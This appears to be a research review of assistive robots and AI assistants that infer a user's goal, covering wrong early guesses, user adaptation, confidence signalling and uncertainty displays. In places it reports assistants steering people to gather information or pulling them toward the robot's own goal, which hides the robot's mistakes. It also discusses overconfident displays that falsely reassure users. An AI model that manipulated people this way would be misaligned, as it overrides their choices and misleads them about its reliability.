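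*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games remove incentives to deceive that can arise from training an assistant on people's feedback. In such a game, learning about the shared goal is valuable only if it leads to better help. The kitchen robot has no such guarantee, because it gets a separate reward for information. If the designer sets λ₂ too high, the robot may steer a person in order to learn something it hardly needs to know. Even an assistant with exactly the right goal could steer a person who would rather have answered a question.

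Steering may also leave the person with the harder steps. Ghose and colleagues assume that every step takes the same time, whoever does it, so their results can't show whether this happened. In the feeding task, the shared step was the tedious one, and people were better off when the robot took it. In the kitchen, the shared steps may be the easier ones. Fetching a spoon or some water suits many recipes, while pouring an ingredient into a particular container suits only a few. The robot will therefore tend to fetch and leave the pouring to the person, which is a poor arrangement for someone who wanted a robot because they find pouring difficult. That person might find even a 5-second question less of a burden.

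The method also assumes that the person has already chosen a meal. Someone gathering vegetables may plan to decide later between a salad and a stew, but the robot will finish the gathering for them, and they will have to decide earlier than planned. If they then put the kale in whichever container is nearer, the robot will treat this as evidence of a goal they had all along.

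## What happens when an assistant acts on a wrong early guess?

When an assistant acts on a wrong guess, it changes the situation and the person has to respond, and that response can look like confirmation that the guess was right. The lid example leaves out this effect because it includes only a one-off loss of 10 seconds from a mistake.

Aronson and Admoni saw an assistant act on a wrong early guess when they tested whether eye gaze could predict a person's goal. Twelve people at home used a joystick and a video link to make a robot arm in the laboratory pick up one of two cups. The joystick controlled only part of the arm's motion at a time. People usually began by moving the arm forward and turning the gripper to face the cups, which they had to do for either cup. During that time, a system that knew the right cup could already have been moving the arm sideways and rolling the gripper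 to match the handle.

Each person tried three versions of the assistance, which guessed the cup from the joystick, from gaze or from both. With the joystick, the estimated probability of the correct cup rose gradually, whereas with gaze it usually stayed near 0.5 until the person first looked steadily at a cup and then jumped almost to 1.

In the version that used both gaze and joystick input, gaze produced a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21 of 47 trials, later in 9, and never in 17. The 21 trials were shorter than those with the joystick version, by somewhere between 7% and 45%, and people used the joystick less. The researchers did not control which trials had an early prediction, and people who look at their cup promptly may simply be quicker. But the assistance also began moving the arm sideways sooner in these trials, while its forward movement was much the same across all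 trials, which is the effect an early guess should have.

Across all the trials, adding gaze to the joystick did not improve time, joystick use or people's ratings. Early predictions may have been too rare to help, or bad ones may have cancelled out the gain from good ones.

With gaze alone, trials took between 13% and 80% longer than with the joystick version, partly because people never looked steadily at either cup in 33 of 95 trials. A wrong guess was worse than no guess: if someone glanced at the left cup while heading for the right one, the arm moved left. The person then watched the gripper and the left cup to avoid a collision, and the system counted these looks as further evidence for the left cup. Pushing the joystick all the way towards the other cup didn't correct the guess, because this version ignored the joystick when it inferred the goal. Participants described it as "like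 trying to hold onto a slimy eel while it attempts to wriggle away", and some changed their goal to suit the robot. Only one of the 12 correctly said which versions had responded to their gaze, so most had no way of knowing that they should look elsewhere.

### Why watching longer doesn't help

In a simplified version of the two-cup example, suppose the person wants the right cup, and 70% of their looks normally fall on the cup they want. Once the arm heads for the left cup, 70% of their looks fall on the left cup instead, because they are trying to steer away from it. Without accounting for this, the robot counts every look at the left cup as evidence that the person wants it.

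The first look misleads the robot 30% of the time. When it does, the robot's belief has only a 43% chance of ever returning to even odds. Across all possible sequences of looks, the robot ends up permanently wrong in 30% of cases, exactly as often as if it had decided after one look. Watching longer makes it more confident but no more accurate, whereas a robot that kept its arm still could reach any desired accuracy by watching long enough.

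Joystick input is safer evidence than gaze, because people push against a movement they don't want. If gaze indicates the wrong cup with probability 0.95 and the joystick indicates the right cup with the same probability, the combined belief is 0.50 for each cup, and the arm heads for a point between them.

Even so, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, found a similar problem in the hedging method of Javdani and colleagues, which uses only joystick input. Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched thousands of simulated layouts for those where the robot took longest. The robot sometimes failed even when the simulated user steered almost perfectly, because one bottle stood just behind another. The arm came close to the near bottle on its way to the far one and stopped there.

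Part of the cause was a cost function that gave a goal a much lower value once the hand was near it, so the belief shifted to the near bottle. The simulated user also pushed gently when the arm was close to the next point on the planned path, and the robot's pull towards the near bottle cancelled out these pushes. A harder push freed the arm, so a real person would eventually reach the intended bottle but would have to "fight" the robot. The search looked for the worst cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

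The method counts the person's input as evidence but not the arm's movement, so it already excludes the most obvious evidence that the robot itself creates. The case of the near bottle shows that this isn't enough, because what a joystick push seems to mean still depends on where the robot has moved the arm.

### People adapt to the assistant

Javdani and colleagues assume that people don't change their goal or their actions because of the assistance. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested the assumption about actions with a game in which 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles. When the software supplied half the ball's motion, people tended to aim roughly at a cluster of bubbles and leave the details to the software. When it supplied all the motion and used the keys only to infer a target, 10 people described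 pressing keys more or less at random, and one of them said that "it got everything" anyway.

People popped the most bubbles this way, so the assistance was working well. But software that assumes noisy rationality will treat a random key press as a sign of what the person wants, and Aronson and Admoni's bound on regret would not apply to such input.

People may also give up their goal. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that uses this tendency. People used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table, and chose which bottle to take first. The researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice, as it might be if the person's choice were too heavy. The robot pulled towards the other bottle and used the person's response to estimate their adaptability, which is the probability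 that they would switch to the robot's goal after it pulled towards a different one. If they seemed unlikely to switch, the robot followed their choice.

Of the 16 people who worked with this robot, 12 switched to the other bottle in at least one of three trials, and 9 did so in the last one. Only 2 of the 17 people who worked with a robot that followed their lead switched bottles. This second group didn't trust its robot significantly more than the first group trusted the one that pulled. People trusted a third robot, which always went to its own bottle, less than the first robot, which gave in to stubborn partners.

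This experiment was set up so that the robot was right, and people had little reason to care which bottle went first. The researchers had also told them that the robot had a mind of its own, which probably made them more willing to give way. People would presumably be less willing to give up a goal that mattered to them.

If a robot pulls as firmly towards a wrong guess as towards a right one, some people will switch to the goal it guessed, which hides the mistake. Suppose a robot guesses correctly 70% of the time, and three-quarters of people switch when it is wrong. Its guess will match the person's final goal in 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 92.5% of trials, so a designer who checks guesses against where people ended up will greatly overestimate its accuracy. A robot that learns from these records will also treat the goals people switched to as the ones they originally wanted. To avoid this, the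 designer has to find out what people want before the robot moves.

### When the goal is not on the list

An assistant can also become confident in a goal on its list when the person wants something else, as with the customer reaching for a napkin behind the cups. In a demonstration by Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, an ideal path to an unlisted goal soon made the robot certain of a listed one. If the robot had taken control in proportion to its certainty, the person would have had no control.

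To prevent this, their method also measures how well the likeliest goal explains the movement. Instead of fixing β in the formula for noisy rationality, Zurek and colleagues estimate it for each goal from what the person has done so far. Leaving out a constant that comes from the prior,

$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{n}{2W_g}$$

Here W_g is the path's extra cost compared with the best path to goal g, assuming the person finishes as well as possible from the current point, and n is the number of time steps so far times the number of dimensions the person controls. The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely goal, capped at 100%. The example in the table uses n = 20 and an even prior.

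| What the person wants | Extra cost, left cup | Extra cost, right cup | Belief in left cup with β fixed at 1 | β̂ for left cup | Person's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | 2 | 7 | 0.993 | 5 | 20% |
| Napkin | 20 | 25 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 100% |

The belief is the same in both rows because it depends only on the difference between the two costs. The estimate of β also depends on how large the costs are, so the robot helps the person who wants the cup and leaves the other person alone.

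Eleven people tried the method by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. When their goal was on the list, the method worked as well as standard assistance. When their goal was missing from the list, or they wanted to pour from a cup instead of reaching for something, standard assistance pulled them towards a listed goal. With the method, they used less effort and made smaller errors than with standard assistance, and did about as well as with no help. After five demonstrations of the new task, the robot could assist with it, and people needed less effort than without help.

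Zurek and colleagues point out that a very unsteady user can look like someone with an unlisted goal. The robot might withdraw its help from a person with a tremor, who may need it most. The method would probably also miss the problem with gaze, because repeated looks at the left cup fit the left cup very well as a goal.

Without a check of this kind, the person may not be able to reach some places. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) analyses a robot arm that uses the person's input only to update its beliefs and moves toward the average of the goal positions, weighted by its belief in each. The person can shift this average by steering, but only within the region between the listed goals. With three goals, they can stop the arm anywhere inside the triangle the goals form, but not outside it.

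In another experiment, Aronson and Short placed two cups of sweets inside such a triangle and invited passers-by to pick one up with the arm. The assistance pulled the arm towards the three corners, where there was nothing to pick up. Thirty people took part, and they grasped a cup in 42 of 120 attempts, counting each person's first four. Some found positions above a cup where the arm would hold still, and lowered it from there.

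### Strong help, weak help and trust

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, compared weak and strong help when the robot was right about the user's goal and when it was wrong. Eight students controlled a robot by moving their own arms and had to make it grasp the further of two objects. The weak help grew with the robot's confidence but never took over, while the strong help took control as soon as confidence passed a minimum. In half the tasks, the robot aimed for the correct object. In the others, it aimed for whichever object was closer, which was the wrong one at first.

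| Task | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Similar times, preferences split | Weak help faster and preferred |
| Hard | Strong help faster and preferred by everyone | Weak help faster and preferred |

Tasks took 30 seconds longer on average when the robot was wrong. Strong help was 19 seconds slower than weak help overall, but that average reflects a robot that was wrong half the time. If the robot had been right in nine tasks out of ten, strong help might well have been faster on the hard ones.

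After seeing the robot guess wrong, participants said they did not trust the strong help and couldn't tell from the robot's movement whether its guess was right. Some preferred weak help on easy tasks, even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

The longer paper that followed, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), concludes that how much the robot helps should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. This is sensible if the confidence is accurate. But in the gaze experiment, the robot's confidence grew because it was acting on a mistake, so this rule could give the robot more control the longer it was wrong.

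*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports a study in which 30 students and professionals gave their views on AI agents that act without being asked. Trust could be easier to lose than to rebuild, and a return to good behaviour did not necessarily restore it. Participants also minded interference more than mistakes. Only 26.7% were willing to accept correct help that competed with what they were doing, while 97.8% would accept work done overnight even if they had to revise it in the morning. Participants were responding to imagined help, so people might react differently to a real mistake.

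An explanation can help people regain trust faster. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people regained trust more quickly and more fully when a robot explained why it had not helped them immediately. But that robot had declined a request and could explain that it had a good reason. An assistant that explains a wrong guess has to admit a fault, so its explanation may work less well.

People may also want more control when mistakes would be more serious. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people about household robots, participants cared more about keeping their sense of agency when a task seemed riskier.

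### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The most direct remedy for misleading evidence is for the assistant to discount any behavior it may have caused. If the arm is heading for the left cup and people would look at that cup whichever one they wanted, the look should not change the assistant's belief about their goal. Aronson and Admoni suggest, but did not test, a simple version in which the system uses gaze for its first guess and ignores gaze once the joystick input distinguishes the goals. A wrong first guess would still go uncorrected early in the movement, before the joystick input can distinguish them.

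Another remedy is to keep the probability of every goal from falling too low. In the usual calculation, a person who has headed left for a long time must head right for just as long before the robot detects the change. In their control-theoretic paper, Aronson and Short propose multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a number k between 0 and 1 before adding each new piece of evidence. The table uses k = 0.8 and the coffee example's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

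| Steps to the left so far | Steps to the right before the robot favours the right cup | The same with k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 3 |
| 30 | 31 | 4 |

With this change, the belief in the left cup can't rise above 0.986. But good evidence also loses weight, so three uninformative steps would lower a belief of 0.927 to 0.79. The change also wouldn't help the people in the gaze experiment, whose looks kept adding evidence for the wrong cup. Aronson and Short left the user tests to future work.

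Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested a robot with a similar safeguard and a way to withdraw from a mistake in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*. Ten people lined up parts on a table, and the robot pushed the parts together. If a push failed, the person could reach for the robot's arm and guide it by hand. The robot therefore had to distinguish a hand reaching for its arm from one moving to the next part.

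The robot updated its estimate of the person's intention 30 times a second, allowing a 1% chance each time that the intention had changed. When it inferred that the person was reaching for it, it moved to meet their hand. One version then went back to its own task if the hand seemed to be heading for a work area for more than a second. This check relied on places that did not move with the robot, which matters because an arm that moves towards a hand can make the hand seem to be reaching for it.

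| Average in trials with at least one false alarm | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 202 s | 178 s |
| Force the person applied | 1.7 N | 1.0 N |
| Energy the person used | 20 J | 9 J |

All three differences could easily be due to chance. The ratings are better evidence. People gave the robot 4.7 out of 5 for understanding how they wanted to interact when it had the check and 3.7 when it didn't, a significant difference. The study did not vary the 1% allowance, so it can't show how much that helped. People finished much faster, in 64 seconds on average, when they guided a passive robot by hand throughout, but this took more effort.

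A robot can also limit the damage by starting with a step that is easy to reverse. Huang and Mutlu's smoothie robot did this, and its early movements didn't get in the customer's way when it guessed wrong. By contrast, the arm in the gaze experiment was moving the same hand the person was trying to steer.

The best evidence for making an assistant easy to override comes from the cups of sweets. Sixteen people each grasped a cup at most once in their first four attempts. Aronson and Short then raised the person's share of control from 50% to 80% and halved the robot's speed, and the same people succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Practice probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, because nine people who repeated the original setting had 18 successes the first time and 16 the second. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra control from that of the slower speed, which may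 have mattered a good deal because it gave people more time to notice where the arm was going and correct it.

People could correct mistakes even earlier if they could see the robot's plan before it moved. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) proposes displays that show where the robot's next action will conflict with the person's, so that the person can pause or redirect the robot. These displays are design ideas, and the paper lists measures for evaluating them, including how quickly people intervene and how long the team takes to recover.

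## How do people show that they are unsure, and should an AI do the same?

A display of a robot's next action shows a person what the robot is about to do, but not how likely that is to be what they want. Similarly, when the helper at the coffee counter puts a hand on the left-hand drawer, the customer can see which lid is coming, but not whether the helper is 95% sure of it, 55% sure, or just picked a drawer to start with.

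A partner might want to know what a helper is going to do, how sure the helper is, or that the helper does not yet know what the partner wants. One movement can convey all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but a helper can be sure of the next step without knowing what the partner wants. For example, a helper who walks briskly to a spot between the drawers is sure about going there but has no idea about the lid.

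The human evidence is strongest that people show their partners what they are about to do. In the experiments with bottles and hidden targets, people changed their movements to do this, and their partners could use the change. There is also good evidence that people share how confident they are, although most of it comes from tasks in which nobody knows the answer. The best evidence on how people show that they haven't understood comes from conversation, and much less is known about how they show it while working together.

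### Confidence shared through a handle

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how two people combine their judgements when either could be wrong. Each person saw two brief displays of striped patches and said which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If the two disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer.

In the model that best explained the joint answers, people tell each other how confident they are and weight their opinions accordingly. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* gives the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed a line. One umpire saw the foot 2 cm over the line and is typically wrong by 1 cm, while the other saw it 3 cm behind the line and is typically wrong by 3 cm. In the model, an umpire's confidence is the distance they saw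 divided by their typical error, so the first umpire's opinion wins with a confidence of 2 against the second's 1. Averaging the two distances would have favored the second umpire instead.

The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how sharply a person's answers change as the difference in contrast grows. If the two people have sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the model predicts that the pair's sensitivity will be

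$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The table compares this prediction with those of the three other models that Bahrami and colleagues tested. Each figure is the pair's sensitivity divided by that of its better member, so a figure above 1 means that the pair outperforms that member.

| Weaker member's sensitivity as a share of the stronger's | Toss a coin | Follow the more accurate person | Share confidence | Share what each saw and how reliable it is |
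|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Sharing confidence does harm when two observers differ a lot in ability. The poor observer's confidence fluctuates at random as much as the good observer's but carries less information, so adding the two confidences gives the poor observer too much influence.

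Fifteen pairs with similar abilities did better together than their better member did alone, as the model predicts. This advantage disappeared in another experiment when the researchers secretly made one person's display harder to see. It also disappeared when people could tell each other only their choice, even though they found out the correct answer after every trial. Pairs who could talk but never found out the correct answer still did better than their better member.

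In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021) replaced the conversation with motorized handles. Each person first moved a handle left or right to give their own answer. If the two people disagreed, the motors made the handles move together, so each person could feel the other's force. A curtain and headphones blocked other ways of communicating.

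The results for 17 pairs were much like those for pairs who talked. Pairs with similar abilities did better than their better member, and pairs with very different abilities did worse. The second result is less certain because, judging by the number of trials, only four pairs were in that group.

Linked pairs took 2.9 seconds on average to decide, while five groups from the study by Bahrami and colleagues took 13.9 seconds. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the handles. Nobody in either study was in a hurry, so the people who talked may have said more than the decision needed. The linked pairs also knew each other's answers before they started, so the handles only had to convey how sure each person was.

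The side a handle first moved toward, even by 5% of the full distance, predicted 88.5% of the joint choices. But the handles moved together, so the other person had already let them move by then, and the figure partly reflects a decision already under way. Who started first is a better measure of initiative, and it predicted 66.5% of the choices. The person whose answer won also pulled harder, with an average peak force of 0.75 newtons against the other person's 0.43. Pairs took about three times as long to decide together as people took alone, so they didn't simply go along with whoever moved first.

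Pezzulo and colleagues did not ask people how confident they were. They inferred that people shared confidence from the model's fit to the joint choices and from the fact that confident people generally respond faster. The same result could arise more simply if each person pushes in proportion to how sure they are, because the linked handles add up the two pushes, much as the model adds up the two confidences. Neither person would have to read the other's confidence. An assistant that holds the same object as a person might therefore get some of the benefit by pushing gently when it is unsure.

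### Confidence that others can only see

*Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of two, three or four people who could see each other's hands but not feel each other's force. Each group briefly saw four striped patches, one of them tilted differently. Each person privately chose a patch and rated their confidence. They then dragged circles across a shared touchscreen until they had all reached the same corner. Cardboard barriers hid everything but their arms.

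More confident people moved faster towards their preferred corner during the first second. The group was also more likely to adopt the answers of people who moved faster in that second, whether or not those answers were right. At any given speed, though, correct answers had more influence.

The 44 groups were right about 11 percentage points more often than their average member, but about 5 points less often than their best one. Only 11 groups beat their best member. Coucke and colleagues suggest that groups may find it harder to settle on one of four options than one of two, and that a movement across the screen has to show both which answer a person prefers and how sure they are. With practice the groups got better at deciding together, but their members got no better at the visual task.

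The early speed may have been a cue rather than a signal, because people also move faster when they are confident and alone. It can influence an observer either way. *Does interaction matter?* describes a "confidence heuristic", the tendency to judge how reliable information is by how confidently someone expresses it. Because of this tendency, an assistant that always moves fast could seem more reliable than it is.

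Nobody in these experiments knew the answer for certain, but at the coffee counter the customer knows which cup they want, so the helper's guess should count for almost nothing. This is an extreme version of the bottom row of the table, where weighting opinions by confidence makes the pair do worse than its better member. An assistant that moved quickly and firmly could override the customer's choice. Something similar happened when people switched bottles because a robot arm pulled towards the other one. Sharing confidence makes more sense when neither partner knows the answer, such as when both are looking for the lids.

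### How people show that they have not understood

When listeners in a conversation haven't heard or understood something, they usually prompt the speaker to fix it, which linguists call repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, including a sign language, and found 2,053 requests for repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

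All 12 languages had the same three main kinds of request. At the counter, these would be "Huh?", "Which size?" and "Large?" The first, an open request, leaves the problem unspecified, the second identifies what is missing, and the third offers an answer for the speaker to confirm. Listeners generally chose the most specific kind they could. They used open requests much more often when there was noise or when they had been busy with something else, and seldom repeated one that hadn't worked. A request and its answer together took only about as long as the remark they repaired.

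A specific clarifying question takes more work to ask and less to answer. When a helper asks a customer "Large?", the customer can also see what the helper has already worked out. An assistant that asks "What would you like me to do?" whenever it is unsure leaves all the work to the person and hides whatever it has inferred.

People can also ask for repair without words. *Suspending the next turn as a form of repair initiation* (Manrique and Enfield, 2015) describes a "freeze-look" in Argentine Sign Language. Someone who has just been asked a question holds still and looks straight at the questioner, who then repeats or rephrases the question. The freeze-look accounted for 23 of 213 repairs, and in 11 of those 23 the person then had to ask more explicitly. We can't tell how often it works, because Manrique and Enfield counted it only when the questioner repeated the question.

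When signers looked away or squinted as if searching for a word, the other person did not repeat the question. The signers had shown that they understood it and were working on an answer. It seems important for machines to distinguish thinking from not understanding in the same way. If a robot shows a "thinking" light when it doesn't know what a person wants, the person may wait instead of making the request clearer.

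The best causal evidence comes from *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* (Hömke, Levinson and colleagues, 2025), in which 34 people answered a computer character's questions, such as how their weekend had been. A hidden person pressed a button whenever a listener would naturally respond, and each time the software made the character nod, frown briefly or do nothing.

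| What the character did | Average length of answer |
|---|---|
| Only nodded | 41.4 s |
| Nodded, with some nods replaced by nothing | 41.9 s |
| Nodded, with some nods replaced by frowns | 45.2 s |

Answers to the frowning character were still about 3.3 seconds longer with pauses removed, so the extra time was not just hesitation. The effect was only modestly significant (p = 0.025), and the study measured how long people spoke, not whether the extra words would have helped a confused listener.

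Leaving out a nod had no noticeable effect, but holding still after a question led people to repeat it. This may be because a question calls for a reply, so people notice when none comes. If so, an assistant that does nothing will prompt a person to explain only when the person expects it to act.

All of this evidence concerns things people said or signed. It is much less clear how a helper shows that they haven't understood a reach. People who know the goal adjust their signals to a partner's uncertainty, so they must be able to detect it, perhaps because the partner starts slowly or glances at their face. But in the repeated bottle task, these people relied on how earlier grasps had gone, and the eye trackers in the game with cubes and glasses did not record looks at the other player's face.

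Hesitation is also ambiguous. According to *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), people use it to show uncertainty, but also to negotiate who goes first, soften a commitment and coordinate in a shared space. The paper presents recordings of hesitant movements taught by dancers. A customer who sees the helper's hand stop above a drawer might think the helper is letting a colleague reach in first.

### Robots that look sure or unsure

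Roboticists have worked on all three messages, mostly separately. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of this research. For the first message, it cites work by Dragan and colleagues that distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, from legible motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly. People's steady and exaggerated movements differ in much the same way.

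*Legible Shared Autonomy* adapts this idea to show the user which goal a robot has inferred. If the robot infers that the user wants a tissue and not the cup beside it, it moves its arm towards the tissue and clearly away from the cup. Legible motion doesn't by itself show how certain the inference is, though. A wide swing towards the tissue looks equally definite whether the robot gives the tissue a probability of 0.60 or 0.95, unless the designer makes the swing depend on that probability.

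Moon and colleagues recorded people hesitating when they reached for the same object as someone else, and used the pattern of acceleration to design a hesitation movement for a robot arm. Bector and colleagues report that a later version, which could stop or yield, helped people and robots settle such conflicts without words. The robot's hesitation was about who should go first, so this doesn't show that people would recognize it as doubt about what they want. Hough and Schlangen's robot, described in *Dance2Hesitate*, provides closer evidence. It was designed to show different degrees of uncertainty in the way it carried out a task, and this helped observers judge how uncertain it was.

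Bector and colleagues then tested four movements of their own. Fifty-five people watched animations of a robot arm approaching an object and chose from six descriptions, including "none" and "other".

| Movement | Intended meaning | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and fast, with one pause | Confident | 47 of 55 |
| Approaches while looking from side to side | Curious | 29 of 55 |
| Slow, with five pauses and three retreats | Hesitant | 34 of 55 |
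| Four pauses, one abrupt retreat and a shiver | Fearful | 38 of 55 |

All four results are far better than guessing. However, people saw the animations side by side and could compare them, which someone working beside a single robot can't do. When people described the hesitant arm in their own words, they most often used "confused". Fourteen people who saw it chose "fearful" from the list.

People agreed most about confidence. When shown two versions of the confident movement, 49 people thought the faster approach looked more confident and one chose the slower. The clearest sign of hesitation was the number of retreats. The version with more retreats looked more hesitant to 54 people, and one person chose the version with fewer. But the uncertainty in this study was about what the robot could see. It is quite possible that a customer who watched the hesitant arm would conclude that the robot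 had trouble seeing the cups, and would see no reason to make their own reach clearer.

### Could a fast assistant silence the signals it needs?

People signal less to a partner who already seems to know the goal, and they appear to take fast early movement as a sign of confidence. If people treat machines the same way, an assistant that starts quickly may get less help from the person when it has guessed wrong. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested whether people signal less to a machine because it moves fast.

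There is some evidence for both parts of the inference. In the Tower Game, people stopped signalling once the computer had worked out the pattern, and viewers in a study by Bector and colleagues thought a faster robot arm looked more confident. The computer in the Tower Game had the right pattern, though, and the worrying case is a machine that looks just as sure when it has the wrong one.

The earlier example of exaggerated reaching shows how much information the helper could lose by seeming sure. If the helper gives the right-hand cup a probability of only 0.20, a customer who wants that cup can raise the probability to 0.53 by exaggerating the reach by 2 cm. A customer reassured by the helper's brisk manner will reach as usual, which raises it only to 0.29.

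A more sophisticated helper could do even worse. Suppose the helper assumes that customers always exaggerate their reach by 2 cm when it is leaning towards the wrong cup. It then expects the hand to be 3 cm right of the midline if the customer wants the right-hand cup, and 1 cm left if the customer wants the left-hand one. The ordinary reach, 1 cm to the right, is exactly halfway between the two, so it gives the helper no information and the belief stays at 0.20.

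Hedged help may make a robot's uncertainty harder to see. A robot can take a step common to every goal without hesitating, even with no information about the person's goal. If the person takes its speed as a sign that it has understood, they may stop making their goal clear before the robot has to choose.

But a visible mistake may prompt a correction even if the person has stopped signalling. A customer who sees the helper open the wrong drawer will probably say so, and people steering the robot arm pushed back when it went the wrong way. The risk is therefore greatest when a person can see that the assistant is moving confidently but not which goal it is pursuing. Corrections also come later than signals, after the assistant has started on the wrong goal.

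*Legible Shared Autonomy* argues that users waste effort because they can't tell when the robot has inferred their goal, so they keep steering. This is true if the inference is right, but if it is wrong, the continued steering provides the evidence needed to correct it. A display that lets people stop steering should therefore show which goal the robot has inferred, not only that it has inferred one.

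A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have a robot start each trial with a movement that suits both goals, at a random speed, and measure how much people exaggerate their own movements. If people exaggerated less when the robot started fast, that would be good evidence for the inference. They might not, because people sometimes keep signaling to partners who have already understood.

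### The case against showing doubt all the time

One drawback of having an assistant constantly show its uncertainty, to avoid the risk of looking too sure, is the delay. The hesitant robot arm paused five times for 1.67 seconds each, which is 6.7 seconds more than the confident arm's single pause, not counting its retreats and slower approach. In the coffee example, fetching the right lid saves 6 seconds. Hesitating this much would use up all of that time, and shorter pauses looked less hesitant to most viewers.

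A screen or a voice can show doubt without slowing the arm, but the person then has to look or listen. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compared a new assistant with older ones, including Casper. Users complained that Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", even though it speaks only when enough of its guesses agree. A rival system's developers ran this test, and Casper did well in its own study, but the complaints show that an announcement can be a nuisance if the guess behind it is poor.

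According to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), the goal that a vision-language model ranks first often switches back and forth over time. A live display of these guesses would show every switch, including those that don't affect what the robot does next. Averaging the guesses over a few seconds would steady the display but delay showing that the robot's guess had changed.

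Poor calibration is a more serious problem, because displaying confidence can then falsely reassure people. The helper who treated three connected steps as independent had a belief of 0.927 when the correct figure was 0.70. Displaying 0.927 would encourage the customer to relax when nearly a third of such guesses are wrong. Even an accurate number might mislead people. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same expression of confidence, in words or numbers, can stand for very different amounts of uncertainty in different people.

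*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes how partners' confidence ratings move closer together over repeated trials. This may help two people who use the rating scale differently, but if one partner is an overconfident machine, it might only make the person overconfident too.

Most existing systems differ in how they assist as well as in what they show, so it is hard to tell whether a display helps. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the controller the same and varying only how the robot presents its guess, either visually or aloud and in either a sparse or a rich form.

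An assistant should probably show doubt only when the person can do something about it and the next step depends on the answer. While the feeding robot was turning its fork to point downwards, its uncertainty about which bite the person wanted made no difference, and showing it would have been a distraction. Once the fork was pointing down, the robot had to choose. A short pause then, with the fork held midway between the likeliest bites, might have prompted the person to steer, because they would have been expecting it to move.

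## Do these findings carry over to assistants built on language models?

Most of the assistants discussed so far acted by moving an arm, which the person could see. An assistant built on a language model usually has to infer the goal from edits, clicks or half-finished speech, then suggest something, act, ask or stay silent. LookOut had the same options in 1999 but offered only one service, whereas a modern assistant could try to help with almost anything on the screen.

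An assistant in software gets fewer early cues, because a click is over at once, whereas a reach can be observed while it is happening. The actions around a click are also often ambiguous. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone repeatedly pressing undo, who may be confused or may be refining their work. There are also far more possible goals. *Act2Intention* (2026), a dataset of phone use, contains 72,511 intentions across 52 apps, while the kitchen robot that Ghose and colleagues built had 30 recipes to consider. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) tests models on screen activity in which people switch between tasks and browse aimlessly, so an assistant must also recognize when there is nothing to help with.

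Some software actions, such as drafting a paragraph, are easy to undo, while others, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Under the threshold rule, an assistant should draft on a weak guess about the person's goal but send only when it is nearly certain. It can also take many steps before the person reacts, as the cooking-game AI did until researchers slowed it down, so a mistake may have spread by the time anyone notices.

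### How well do models read a partner?

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested what a language model gains from information about its partner. A robot and a simulated human did 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. The same model controlled both, but each planned separately and could not message the other. The researchers tried four models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. They varied whether the agents could see what their partner was doing when they shared a room, whether they pooled what they knew about objects, and whether they had to predict the partner's next action before choosing their own.

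Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary rearranging for all four models, for example from 38.2% to 28.1% of actions for DeepSeek. However, having to predict the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information, by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents committed too early, leaving a job undone because they expected their partner to do it. But the instruction to predict also made the prompts longer, and the models had to fit their prediction, reasoning and choice of action into 250 tokens, so they may instead have planned less well.

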